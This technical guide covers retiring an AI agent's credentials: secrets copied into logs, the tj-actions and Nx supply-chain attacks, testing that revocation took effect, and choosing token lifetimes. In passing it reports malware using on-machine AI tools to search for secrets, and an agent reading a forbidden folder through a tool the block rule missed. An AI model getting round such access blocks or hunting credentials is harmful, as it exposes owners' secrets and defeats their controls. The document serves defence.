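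Another 110 faults involved secrets in command-line arguments, web addresses and similar places. Five faults left secrets in files such as caches and command histories. In one, a skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that other programs on the machine could usually read.

The session logs show people pasting keys into prompts on purpose. About one log in 218 had a credential in a prompt. Mayoral-Vilches found 232 different OpenAI project keys under 112 usernames, so more than a few people do this. The raw number of matches would be misleading, because one GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three of one person's sessions. The users were mostly doing security work, and Mayoral-Vilches says they knew that the software recorded their prompts. Office workers might paste keys more or less often. The count also covers only prompts, so it would miss keys in command output.

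The Moltbook figure is the weakest of the three because a string can look like an API key without being one, and the study does not show how many of the 572 matches worked. These studies show that secrets regularly reach agents' records, but none measures how often somebody finds and misuses one.

### How long a copy stays dangerous

A copy is dangerous until somebody destroys it or the secret stops working. Suppose the team keeps its logs for 90 days, and at 09:50 the support agent's log recorded the 60-minute access token and the API key, which has no expiry.

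| Secret in the log | Secret stops working | Team deletes the log | Copy is dangerous for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute access token | 10:50 | After 90 days | 60 minutes |
| API key, if nobody cancels it | Never | After 90 days | 90 days |
| API key, cancelled at 10:10 | By 10:40, allowing for the deletion delay | After 90 days | At most 50 minutes |

If nobody cancels the key, its copy in the log is dangerous for 90 days, 2,160 times as long as the copy of the token. The danger lasts even longer if somebody reads the log and copies the key on day 20, because deleting the log on day 90 does not affect their copy. Only cancelling the key makes that copy useless. Each copy also has its own deletion date, so if a nightly backup includes the log and the company keeps backups for a year, the key stays exposed for a year.

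The team can shorten the exposure by deleting logs sooner, but transcripts are useful for reviewing an agent's work, and an investigator may need them long after the agent retires. Willison (2025) considered automatic deletion of Claude Code transcripts after 30 days a nasty default and published a setting that delays it for 274 years. A team that uses short-lived tokens or cancels credentials promptly can keep its records without keeping working secrets. The team can't count on old keys to stop working by themselves, since most of the exposed secrets that GitGuardian retested were still valid years later.

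### How the tj-actions attack put secrets into logs

In March 2025, attackers took secrets from memory and published them in build logs. They did this by compromising `tj-actions/changed-files`, a free component that lists which files a developer has changed. More than 23,000 code repositories used it in their automated builds on GitHub. According to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the attackers redirected several of the component's version labels to malicious code. Attackers used the same method against Trivy a year later.

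Whenever a build ran the component, the malicious code searched the memory of the program running the build, extracted its secrets and printed them in the build log. Anyone can read the logs of many public repositories, so the attackers did not need to send the secrets to their own server. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the discovery to March 14. CISA's alert, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), warns that the secrets may be doubly encoded in the logs, so a search for the plain text would miss them.

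SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* reports that the security company Endor Labs counted only 218 repositories that had leaked secrets, fewer than 1% of those using the component. A separate analysis by GitGuardian found 1,104 builds that ran during the attack, 276 of which showed signs of exploitation.

Most of the leaked secrets were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each build. SC Media gives their lifetime as 24 hours, while SC Media UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* reports that they expire when the build finishes. Both can be true if 24 hours is the upper limit. An attacker would have had to find a token in the log and use it before the build finished. Some repositories also leaked credentials for AWS, for Docker, which distributes packaged software, and for npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Those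 credentials did not expire with the build, so anyone who copied one could use it until its owner revoked it.

CISA told affected organisations to treat every exposed secret as compromised and replace it immediately. An owner who waits for evidence of misuse might never find any, because reading a public log leaves little trace in the owner's records. The first sign might be an unexplained cloud bill.

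### Whether copies matter if an intruder can already control the agent

Some engineers see little point in worrying about secrets in memory, because anyone who can read an agent's memory could already make the agent's calls directly. This is largely true while the agent is running, and wiping a secret from memory after each request would hardly slow such an intruder down.

The intruder loses control when the process ends, or at the latest when the team rebuilds the machine, but a copied secret keeps working from any computer. The malicious code in the tj-actions attack ran only during each build, but the AWS credentials it printed stayed valid afterwards. Ganesan describes a similar attack in 2025, in which malicious versions of Nx, a software-building tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The code used AI tools already on the machines to search for secrets. Removing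 Nx from a machine would not have cancelled any of the stolen credentials.

The objection is also about memory, but most copies in an agent's records are easier to reach. A support engineer who can search the log platform may have no way to control the agent, but can copy its API key from a log entry. The same applies to employees of a monitoring vendor and to anyone who can open the backups. The objection would be much stronger if the agent had no reusable secret, either because a broker kept the key away from it or because its token worked only with a private key locked inside the machine.

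The team should therefore cancel the secret first, because that protects against every copy at once, including those nobody can find. Clearing strings from a program's memory takes a lot of effort for a small gain.

### Searching for the copies and dealing with them

The support agent's API key should stop working by 10:40, and its two self-contained tokens expire by 10:55. Copies of those secrets are harmless after that, so the search is mainly for secrets missing from the list, such as a manager's personal token or a password that a customer typed into a support ticket.

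1. **End the processes.** The team stops the agent, its sub-agent, any connectors running on the same machine and any programs they started. If investigators need the contents of memory, they capture them first and protect the capture as carefully as a password.
2. **Search the records.** The team searches transcripts, saved memories, tool-call logs, traces, configuration files, command histories, temporary folders and crash dumps, then the backups of all of these. It includes the evidence exported at 10:00.
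3. **Cancel what the search finds.** The team adds each new secret to the credential list and cancels it, even if the log was private and nobody seems to have misused it.
4. **Redact or delete the copies.** The team replaces each secret with its credential ID, so the record still shows which key the agent used. It deletes crash dumps and machine snapshots that nobody needs.

Searching for a known secret can create another copy, because the search tool may save the query in its own history. It is safer to cancel the secret first, or to search for only its first few characters. For unknown secrets, teams use scanners that recognise the formats of common keys, but these miss some. In *SlotGuard*'s example, the key was inside shell syntax that supplied a default value, where a scanner looking for a simple `name=value` pair would miss it. The team should also search for the names of environment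 variables and for the word "Authorization".

Redaction works better if it happens before the software writes the log. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and signed links, but keeping the connector's name and a request identifier. Web addresses need particular attention because ordinary server logs record them. One economic data service in their tests requires callers to put their API key in the address.

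Deletion commands may also leave some data behind. Claude Code has a `claude purge` command that removes a project's transcripts and saved memories. According to Anthropic, it doesn't remove the agent's temporary working folder or any memory snapshots that a user made with a debugging command. These snapshots contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held. Someone has to delete those files by hand.

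Blocking the agent from reading credential files reduces the number of copies but is not fully reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a user's report that Claude Code read files in a forbidden folder with a tool that the blocking rule didn't cover.

Deleting a copy prevents anyone from reading it later, but someone may already have read it. When GitGuardian analysed the tj-actions attack, the logs of 256 builds in 237 repositories were apparently gone. If the owners deleted them, they may have destroyed their only record of which secrets had leaked. A team that finds a secret in a log should therefore write down the secret's credential ID before deleting anything.

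Copies may also be beyond the owner's reach. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed secrets from the original repositories, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control. The developers could ask each fork's owner to delete the secret, but cancelling it with its issuer would make every copy useless without the fork owners' help.

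## Testing that access has ended

The support agent's offboarding record lists the command to revoke its tokens as "accepted at 10:15", but the completion time is still blank. To fill it in, the team needs evidence that the services now refuse the agent. The most direct test is to try the old credentials and see whether they fail.

### What a success message shows

A success message confirms only the step that the system sending it has finished, as with the 204 reply in Parecki's proposal.

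Some issuers also send revocation notices to the services that accept their tokens. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, sets out the standard way to do this. The receiving system checks that the notice is genuine, stores it and replies with the code 202. It should reply immediately and do any other work afterwards, so the issuer can get a 202 before any gateway has started refusing the agent. Notices are also "not commands", so a receiver may ignore one. After replying, the receiver can't count on the issuer to resend the notice.

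Wes recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the final denied access, and asking for a witnessed test in which old tokens, sessions and derived credentials all fail.

### Trying the old credentials

The team needs one harmless call for each service, such as reading a dummy record. It should make each call before revoking anything, to confirm that the call works. Otherwise, a later refusal might only mean that someone mistyped the address.

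The test call has to need the same kind of permission as the agent's real work. For the cloud session, reading a dummy file in the support folder is a better test than the AWS call that returns the name of the credentials' owner. That call changes nothing, but according to its AWS reference page, *GetCallerIdentity*, it needs no permission and works even under a policy that explicitly denies it. It would keep succeeding after the 10:06 deny policy, and the team would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

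A timeout, a rate limit or a network fault can make a call fail even though the old credential still works. To rule these out, the team can send the same call with a credential that should still be valid. If both calls fail, the team still doesn't know whether the old credential works.

The team then repeats the call and records the times of the last acceptance and the first refusal after it. Here is a made-up log for the API key, which the reporting team cancelled at 10:10.

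| Time | Test from the US | Test from Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Refused | Accepted |
| 10:18 | Accepted | Refused |
| 10:26 | Refused | Accepted |
| 10:27 to 10:45 | All refused | All refused |

The last call was accepted at 10:26, and calls were refused from 10:27 onward. Someone who tested with a single call from the US at 10:12 would have been refused and recorded the end of access 14 minutes too early.

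The test also needs many calls. Suppose 5% of a provider's servers still accept a deleted key and each call reaches a server at random. The chance that 20 calls all fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so 20 refusals are weak evidence that access has ended. The chance that 90 calls all fail is about 1%. In practice a provider may keep sending one caller to the same few servers, which is why Leon tested Google's keys from three regions at once. If the organisation runs its own gateways, the team should call each one directly, because a load balancer might never send the test to the gateway that missed the revocation.

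Some applications also keep their own login sessions, which can continue after the identity provider has disabled the account. Wes suggests asking the application's owner whether disabling an identity ends those sessions too. If the owner isn't sure, the team should open a session before the offboarding and check whether it still works afterwards.

Test calls look just like calls from someone using stolen credentials, so the team should tell each service's operators when the test will run and which addresses it will come from.

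### Testing without keeping live secrets

A negative test needs the secret in plaintext, so a team that saves the agent's old keys for testing creates more copies of them. One alternative is a matched test credential. When the team creates a key for the agent, it also creates a second key of the same type from the same issuer. The second key can access only the dummy record, so a thief who stole it could read nothing else. The team later revokes both keys in the same way and tests only the second.

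The test credential must match the agent's in whatever the revocation acts on. If a service will block the agent by name, the test token must carry the agent's name. A test cloud session must have started before the deny policy's cutoff time.

A matched credential tests the revocation process, but it can't show that an administrator revoked the right key. They could revoke the test key and mistype the ID of the real one. The team should also check the real key's ID in the issuer's records and look in the service's log for the last successful call with it. The two keys may also stop working at different times, since Leon's keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion. The team should wait for the longest delay anyone has measured, even if the test key fails sooner.

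Some services offer only keys that cover a whole account, so a test key matched to the real one would be just as dangerous. In that case, or if nobody created a test credential in time, the team can leave the real key in the secret store and have the test program read it from there without printing it. The team deletes the key after the test.

Refresh tokens are awkward to test because, if revocation has failed, the test gives the tester another hour of access. Using a matched refresh token that grants access only to the dummy record makes this harmless.

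### Six stages from the issuer's record to the prevented action

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. In their setup, an issuer sends notices to receivers, which pass them to the gateways that check the agent's calls.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
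| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the agent and has returned a receipt |
| C5 | No action by the agent has taken effect through any gateway during a set observation period |

They consider a revocation complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 show progress but don't count towards completion.

They also prove that no one can tell from stages C0 to C3 alone whether a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but different outcomes. In one, every gateway gets the notice and refuses the agent. In the other, a receiver fails to reach one gateway, which lets a call through. Anyone who sees only the first four stages must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. The proof does not cover systems with stronger guarantees, such as gateways that refuse every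 call when they lose contact with their receiver.

Receipts from the gateways are not sufficient either. Liu and colleagues applied three rules to eight test cases, only one of which was complete. The rule that stopped at C3 wrongly marked the other seven as complete, and the rule that stopped at C4 wrongly marked five. In three of those five, the agent's calls had already got through. The full rule made no mistakes, but the researchers had written the cases to check that rule, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than the other rules' failures.

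### The 16-machine experiment

Liu and colleagues then tested a real deployment on 16 rented AWS machines. The issuer, an open-source login system called Keycloak, sent notices to two receivers, A and B, each responsible for four of the eight gateways. Behind the gateways, one service created files and another added rows to a database. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

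Each round used the same 225 calls under three conditions. Under normal delivery, both receivers passed on the revocation. In the fault condition, a firewall rule blocked only receiver B's connections to its gateways. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and tried again.

| Condition | Receiver B's reply | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 202 | 4 | 0 of 225 |
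| Fault | 202 | 0 | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | Notice already stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |

The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The issuer's view was identical in the first two conditions because both receivers had acknowledged and stored the notice.

The researchers assigned the calls to the eight gateways in turn, so each of receiver B's four gateways got 28, for a total of 112. If B had been responsible for only two gateways, 56 calls would have taken effect. The 49.78% therefore reflects this setup and is not a failure rate, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often such faults happen in practice. It does show that a service can acknowledge and store a revocation while half of its gateways keep accepting the agent.

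The researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, and Keycloak's notice feature was experimental. To check whether their own gateway code caused the gap, they repeated the test on one machine with OPA, a widely used program for making access decisions, and the gap appeared again.

In another test, a receiver that fetched notices from Keycloak instead of waiting for them passed on the revocation correctly. But fetching could not have recovered a notice that the receiver had already acknowledged when Keycloak sent it, because Keycloak no longer listed that notice as pending. A repair therefore has to start from a missing gateway receipt or a separate record of revocations.

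### The live-agent run

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent may change its behaviour after a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 mini to run an agent from MCPMark, a set of test tasks for tool-using agents. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call, before it saw the result, and then let it continue.

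| | Normal delivery | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with calls after the revocation | 17 | 18 |
| Calls after the revocation | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls under normal delivery, probably because it tended to give up after a refusal. The two totals therefore can't be compared as if the agent had tried the same actions each time. Under the fault, 16 of the 20 runs changed something, even though the agent finished only four tasks across all 60 runs, including the 20 with no revocation. A more capable agent might make fewer calls and do more with each.

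Three of the normal runs made no calls after the revocation. Liu and colleagues recorded these as giving no evidence, because the gateways had nothing to refuse. A team should read its own logs the same way. If the support agent's key has made no calls since 10:10, the service may have stopped accepting it, or nobody may have tried it.

### Finished, not finished or cannot tell

Work that a service has already accepted needs a different check. In Zhu and Wang's example, a retired agent's message was still waiting in a worker's queue after the task was cancelled, the token was revoked and the process exited. Their method handles such work even when another agent shares the worker.

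The method retires the first agent's authority at the issuer, then has each service refuse any new action based on it. The shared worker can continue a job only if the other agent's authority is sufficient by itself for that job, and the service must record the switch to that authority.

Each service also lists the actions it accepted before its barrier was in place. The method accounts for each of these actions but doesn't undo them. It also accounts for messages between services, because two services can both report empty queues while a message is in transit between them. Every message therefore needs its own identifier and a record of its outcome.

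The method then gives one of three verdicts, which Zhu and Wang call "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate":

- **Finished:** every registered service has its barrier, and the records account for all earlier work and messages.
- **Not finished:** there is evidence of something still open, such as a queued job.
- **Cannot tell:** nothing is known to be open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

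One live job makes the verdict "not finished", even if another service hasn't replied. Waiting never turns "cannot tell" into "finished". Even if a service has acknowledged a cancellation request, it must stay at "cannot tell" if it has no barrier, no reliable expiry time, no way to look up a job's final state and no effects that anyone else can observe.

Zhu and Wang tested a program that follows these rules in 17 cases. Five of them compared ways of stopping an action that a worker had already scheduled:

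| What the program did | Cases | Scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Took effect |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority at the issuer | 1 | Took effect |
| Did both and added a barrier at the receiving service | 2 | Refused |

The barrier also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its records before the revocation. Of the 17 cases, six ended as "finished", three as "not finished" and two as "cannot tell". The other six were the two cancellation-only cases and four attempts to misuse records, such as reopening a closed message. A separately written checker produced the same results for all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered.

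The actions were harmless entries in a local file, so the suite shows only that the program follows its own rules. The tests don't address whether a real mail or payment service could supply the necessary barriers and records.

The method also depends on a complete register of services. If a service is missing from the register, the verdict could be "finished", with no warning to the team, while the agent still has access to that service. The team does get a warning when a registered service supplies no evidence, because the verdict is then "cannot tell".

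### What each method can certify

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| **Certifies** | The listed gateways refused the agent, and none of the listed calls took effect | The retired authority can cause no new action at any registered service |
| **Period covered** | The observation period only | From each service's barrier onwards |
| **Relies on** | Gateway receipts and a separate count of effects | Barriers that hold, and complete records from every service |
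| **Tested on** | 16 cloud machines, with real files and database rows | One local program |

Suppose nobody had deleted the mail service's 10:30 job, and the team watched the gateways from 10:15 to 10:25. Liu and colleagues' check could report completion, because every gateway refused the agent and nothing took effect in those ten minutes. But Zhu and Wang's method would report "not finished" because the mail service still held the job.

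Zhu and Wang's guarantee is stronger because it extends into the future, but harder to get, since every service has to cooperate. An organisation could apply Liu and colleagues' check to its own gateways now. For outside services that send no receipts, repeated test calls are a reasonable substitute for C4, and looking for new files, messages or payments is a substitute for C5. Any team can use the three verdicts in its records without special software.

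### The support agent's completion record

Here is the support agent's record at 11:00, with invented test results. The team had created matching test credentials for everything except the sub-agent's token, which the agent obtained while running.

| Item | Action taken | Last acceptance seen | Lasting refusal from | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud session | Deny policy, 10:06 | 10:06 | 10:07 | Test reads of a dummy file | Finished |
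| API key | Cancelled, 10:10 | 10:26 | 10:27 | Test calls from two regions until 10:45; no later use of the real key in the service's log | Finished |
| Access token for customer records | Agent blocked by name, 10:08 | 10:08 | 10:09 | Test reads of a dummy record | Finished |
| Sub-agent's token | Block requested but not applied in time | Not tested | 10:55 | Expiry time, which the order-history service checks | Finished |
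| Refresh token | Agent blocked, 10:03; token revoked, 10:15 | 10:02 | 10:04 | Test exchange at the login system | Finished while the block remains |
| Mail job due at 10:30 | Deleted, 10:20 | Not applicable | Not applicable | No messages in the mail service's log by 10:45 | Finished |
| Jobs started at the outside service with the API key | None | Unknown | Unknown | The service can't list them | Cannot tell |

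The verdict on the refresh token is qualified because a refusal at 10:16 doesn't show whether the 10:15 revocation worked. The login system had already been blocking the agent since 10:03. The team could find out by lifting that block, but this would restore the agent's access if the revocation had failed. It is safer to leave the block in place permanently and record that the team relies on it to keep the agent out.

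The last row stays at "cannot tell" because the outside service accepts long-running jobs but doesn't show which ones are waiting. The key no longer works, but a job the agent started at 09:40 might still run. The reporting team, which owns the account, can ask the service's support team for a list and watch the account for unexpected activity. Until support replies, the row needs a named owner and a date for the next check.

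At 10:30 the overall verdict was "not finished" because the sub-agent's token still worked. From 10:55 it was "cannot tell". The team can now mark the agent as retired, since every listed credential has stopped working, but the record stays open for the last row. At 02:00 the document service accepts the request from the `support-agent-test` client, which none of the day's tests covered because it was missing from the list. The record would then need a new row, and the overall verdict would go back to "not finished" until the team cancelled the client's key and tested it.

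## Choosing lifetimes for scoped credentials

The forgotten `support-agent-test` key still worked at 02:00 because a developer had created it in the spring without an expiry date. With a 30-day lifetime, it would have stopped working months before the offboarding, even though it was missing from the administrator's list. A team preparing its next agent can set limits like this, but shorter lifetimes mean more renewals and more dependence on the issuer.

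### What a lifetime limits

A short lifetime helps most at services that never check for revocation, such as the customer-records service. When a token expires, every copy also stops working at the same time, including copies in backups and log files that nobody found.

A lifetime limits nothing while the agent can still renew. Even with five-minute tokens, the countdown starts only when someone closes the renewal path.

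Services may also accept a token slightly past its expiry time, to allow for differences between clocks. Microsoft's token-checking library for .NET allows five minutes by default. That adds little to an hour-long token but doubles the life of a five-minute one, so a team that shortens token lifetimes should also check this setting.

### How much life a token has left

Here L stands for a token's full lifetime, not the remaining lifetime as in the earlier calculation of the revocation window. Programs usually renew a token before it expires, after some fraction f of its lifetime. The agent's newest token is therefore between 0 and fL old. If the renewal path closes at a random moment, every age in that range is equally likely. The remaining life is L minus the age, which gives:

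- a shortest remaining life of (1 − f)L, just before a renewal
- a longest remaining life of L, just after one
- a mean of L(1 − f/2), halfway between the two

A 60-minute token renewed after 80% of its lifetime has between 12 and 60 minutes left at any moment, with a mean of 36. An agent that makes two calls a second could make 4,320 calls in 36 minutes.

A shorter lifetime means the issuer must handle more renewal requests. Each agent renews once every fL seconds, so N agents send N/(fL) requests a second. The table uses f = 0.8 and 10,000 agents.

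| Lifetime | Remaining life | Mean | Calls in the mean time | Renewals a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 360 | 42 |
| 15 minutes | 3 to 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 1,080 | 14 |
| 60 minutes | 12 to 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 4,320 | 3.5 |
| 12 hours | 2.4 to 12 hours | 7.2 hours | 51,840 | 0.3 |

Shortening token lifetimes from 60 minutes to five cuts the number of calls a retired agent can still make to a twelfth, but multiplies renewals by 12. With five-minute tokens, 10,000 agents make an average of 42 renewal requests a second. That is a modest load for a large login system, but the requests may not be evenly spread. If all 10,000 agents start work at 09:00 with 60-minute tokens, they will all renew at 09:48. Developers can avoid this by having each agent renew at a slightly different time.

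### How scope and lifetime combine

A token's scope limits what each call can do, and its lifetime limits how long the calls can continue. Suppose a thief copies one of two tokens just after it is issued and uses it to make two calls a second. The first token lasts five minutes and covers the whole customer-records account, where one call can return 100 records. The second lasts 12 hours but can only read the support agent's 40 open tickets.

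| | Broad token, 5 minutes | Narrow token, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calls possible | 600 | 86,400 |
| What the thief can read | 60,000 customer records | 40 tickets and any updates to them |
| Can change or delete records | Yes | No |
| Can create a new key | Yes | No |

The broad token is much more dangerous, although it allows less than 1% as many calls. Its short lifetime may not end the thief's access, because the thief could use one call in the first second to create a key that never expires.

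The comparison would change if the narrow token could send customer messages. Each extra call would then do more harm, and the token could send 86,400 messages in 12 hours. Lifetime matters most for actions that do more harm when repeated, such as sending messages or running up charges. For an action that does its damage in one call, such as deleting a database, a narrower scope is the better protection.

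Narrow scopes are harder to set for agents because agents choose their tools while running. Some organisations respond by granting permissions broad enough for every path the agent might take. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, instead recommends issuing a token for each task, with a default lifetime of five minutes. The agent can renew the token, but only with the same scope or a narrower one.

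### What providers allow

The main providers listed these lifetimes in their documentation in 2025. Providers change them, so a team should confirm the current values before relying on them.

| Provider | Credential | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Session opened by taking on a role | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| AWS | Session opened with a user's own key | 12 hours | 36 hours |
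| AWS | Access key | No expiry | No limit |
| Google Cloud | Service account access token | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the organisation allows it |
| Google Cloud | Service account key | No expiry | No limit, unless the organisation sets one |
| Microsoft Entra | Access token | 60 to 90 minutes | 24 hours, or 28 with continuous access evaluation |
| Microsoft Entra | Refresh token | 90 days, restarting at each renewal | No fixed end |
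| Microsoft Entra | Application secret | 6 months | 24 months, if created in the admin console |
| GitHub | App installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GitHub | Fine-grained personal access token | 30 days | 366 days, unless the organisation changes the limit |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini | API key | No expiry | No limit |

Most of the temporary credentials last about an hour by default, while many of the keys used to obtain them last for years or never expire. An organisation could shorten the lifetimes of all its access tokens and still have an old key that can be used to obtain new ones. Nearly every agent needs access to a language model, and the keys for these models also never expire by default.

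Microsoft allows tokens to last up to 28 hours under continuous access evaluation because the service can refuse a token early. If the notices that trigger a refusal don't arrive, the token can keep working until it expires.

AWS sets a stricter limit when a program uses one role's session to assume another role. The second session can last at most an hour, even if the second role normally permits longer. When it ends, the program can open another, provided the first session is still valid.

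### What NIST recommends

On September 15, NIST (2026) announced its final guidance on protecting tokens, written with CISA. According to Mascellino, it recommends that access and identity tokens last no more than an hour and requires services to reject expired tokens. It also forbids writing tokens to logs. The guidance is voluntary. It applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use, but NIST and CISA are still working on guidelines for the wider risks of agents' access.

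*NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the guidance mainly covers systems that check digitally signed tokens. The one-hour limit therefore doesn't directly apply to an ordinary API key.

The December 2025 draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), gives more of the reasoning, but the final version may differ in its details. For example, the draft recommended replacing signing keys every 30 days if a provider's customers share them, whereas Mascellino reports a final limit of 90 days for high-impact systems and a year for others.

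In the draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a single threshold as "very challenging to pin down" because systems have such different protections. They offer an hour as a general recommendation, advise shorter lifetimes for riskier resources, and ask cloud providers to let customers choose. They also list four protections that could justify a different period:

- the ability to revoke tokens
- detection of stolen tokens from unusual use
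- registration of the devices or network addresses that may use a token
- proof that the caller holds a matching private key

The draft allows refresh tokens to last longer than access tokens, since an issuer can refuse a renewal without making every access token revocable. But for programs that renew without a person present, as many agents do, it recommends extra controls, including device registration and theft detection. For riskier processes, an organisation may choose not to use refresh tokens and instead require a new sign-in when the access token expires.

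Galluzzo and Regenscheid also accept that it may be technically impossible to cancel all of a user's self-contained tokens at once. They suggest that issuers consider Parecki's proposal for revoking everything under one user's name and a draft standard for publishing the status of individual tokens. An hour is a compromise for systems with incomplete revocation. It is a reasonable default for the support agent, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid give no measurements showing that an hour is safer than two hours or much riskier than 15 minutes.

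### Checking the figure of 21,666 agent-hours

Artis argues for shorter lifetimes using the example of a system of 100 agents that complete two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens. It calculates that "across 1,000 daily cycles", the tokens would remain valid after their tasks had finished for a total of 21,666 agent-hours a day, during which a stolen token would still work.

Each token has 13 minutes left when its task ends. For 100 agents each running 1,000 cycles a day, that adds up to 1.3 million minutes, or about 21,667 hours. This is the total unused lifetime of 100,000 separate tokens. It can't be how long the agents are exposed, because 100 agents have only 2,400 agent-hours in a day. At any moment, about 900 tokens from finished tasks would still be valid.

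The assumptions are also inconsistent if each agent does one task at a time. An agent could then do only 720 two-minute tasks a day, and the total would fall to 15,600 hours. If the 1,000 cycles were shared among all the agents, the total would be only 217 hours.

Artis wrote the design that the article recommends, so the choice of a large total isn't surprising. The 13 minutes is more useful, because that is how long someone who steals a single token can use it after the task ends. With Artis's five-minute default, it would be three minutes.

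### Whether thieves are too fast for expiry to help

Unit 42 reported in October 2023 that a group mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts was using AWS keys within five minutes of their exposure on GitHub. A thief that fast would still have at least 55 minutes with a new 60-minute token, and no practical lifetime can prevent the first few calls.

Expiry can still limit the total harm, which often builds up over days or weeks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credits. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that nobody noticed the theft for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the credits and believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. If the key had expired after an hour and the attackers couldn't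 renew it, they would have had to steal another one every hour.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes similar thefts investigated by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, some of which led to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. At a steady rate, that is about $4,200 an hour or $350 in five minutes. These figures come from companies that needed help with an incident, so they probably overstate the typical loss.

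Some thieves sell stolen credentials instead of using them. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) notes that underground markets seek credentials for language models. A key that never expires stays valuable while a seller looks for a buyer, but an hour-long token would probably expire before anyone bought it. Because other thieves use credentials quickly, it makes sense to watch for unusual use as well, but their speed doesn't justify leaving keys without an expiry date.

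### When the issuer stops working

Agents with short-lived tokens stop soon after their issuer does. In December 2020, a fault in Google's sign-in system made services that required a Google account unavailable for about 50 minutes. Suppose a company's own login system fails for that long and can't renew any tokens. With the same renewal pattern as before, this is what would happen to its agents:

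| Lifetime | Agents that lose access | Average time without access, across all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | All | 47 minutes |
| 15 minutes | All | 41 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 79% | 15 minutes |
| 12 hours | None | None |

The table assumes that services keep accepting unexpired tokens and that every agent renews as soon as the issuer recovers. But thousands of agents trying to renew at once could slow the recovery.

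Agents can also renew earlier. If they renewed their 60-minute tokens after 30 minutes instead of 48, the average time without access would fall from 15 minutes to about seven. But tokens would have an average of 45 minutes left at offboarding instead of 36, and the issuer would handle 5.6 renewals a second instead of 3.5.

A long lifetime doesn't guarantee that a token will work until it expires. In March 2021, Microsoft accidentally removed a signing key, and applications stopped trusting tokens signed with it, including ones that had not expired. Some services didn't fully recover until the next day.

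A company might accept an interruption for an agent that issues refunds, but not for one that monitors hospital equipment. It can give the two agents' credentials different lifetimes, or run a second issuer for the agents that must keep working.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

When a long task fails because its one-hour token expires, renewing the token during the task is usually a safer fix than issuing a 12-hour token, because the issuer can refuse the next renewal if the team retires the agent halfway through.

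An issuer can also cap the number of renewals, as Artis proposes. If tokens last for L and are renewed after a fraction f of that time, a cap of R renewals means the last token expires L + RfL after the first is issued. An eight-hour task that uses 60-minute tokens, renewed after 48 minutes, needs nine renewals, and a cap of nine ends its access after eight hours and 12 minutes. With five-minute tokens renewed at the same fraction, the task would need 119 renewals. Under heartbeat renewal, the issuer renews only while it receives a regular signal that the agent should continue.

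An agent can ask for new permission when it reaches a risky step late in a task. South describes a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent's request appears on the user's device. The agent can continue with other work until the user replies. This lets a company leave payment permission out of the agent's ordinary token, though a user who receives too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

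Some tasks can't renew their credentials because of the software they use. For example, a connector may read its token only at launch. The team then has to fix the connector, restart it regularly or accept a longer lifetime for that one credential. The team should record the exception so that whoever retires the agent knows about it.

### Limiting the number of uses

A token can also have a limit on how many times it works. Suppose the support agent looks up no more than 200 customers an hour, and each of its 60-minute tokens allows 250 lookups. Someone who steals one can make at most 250 lookups, compared with an average of 4,320 before a token without this limit expires. The limit also stops an agent stuck in a loop.

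A service can check a token's signed expiry time against its own clock, but to enforce a use limit it has to store how many times each token has been used. If ten servers keep separate counts, a token limited to 250 uses could work 2,500 times. The servers need a shared record to enforce the real limit, and a service that consults a shared record on every call could check for revocations there too. Use limits therefore give up much of the speed and independence that make self-contained tokens attractive.

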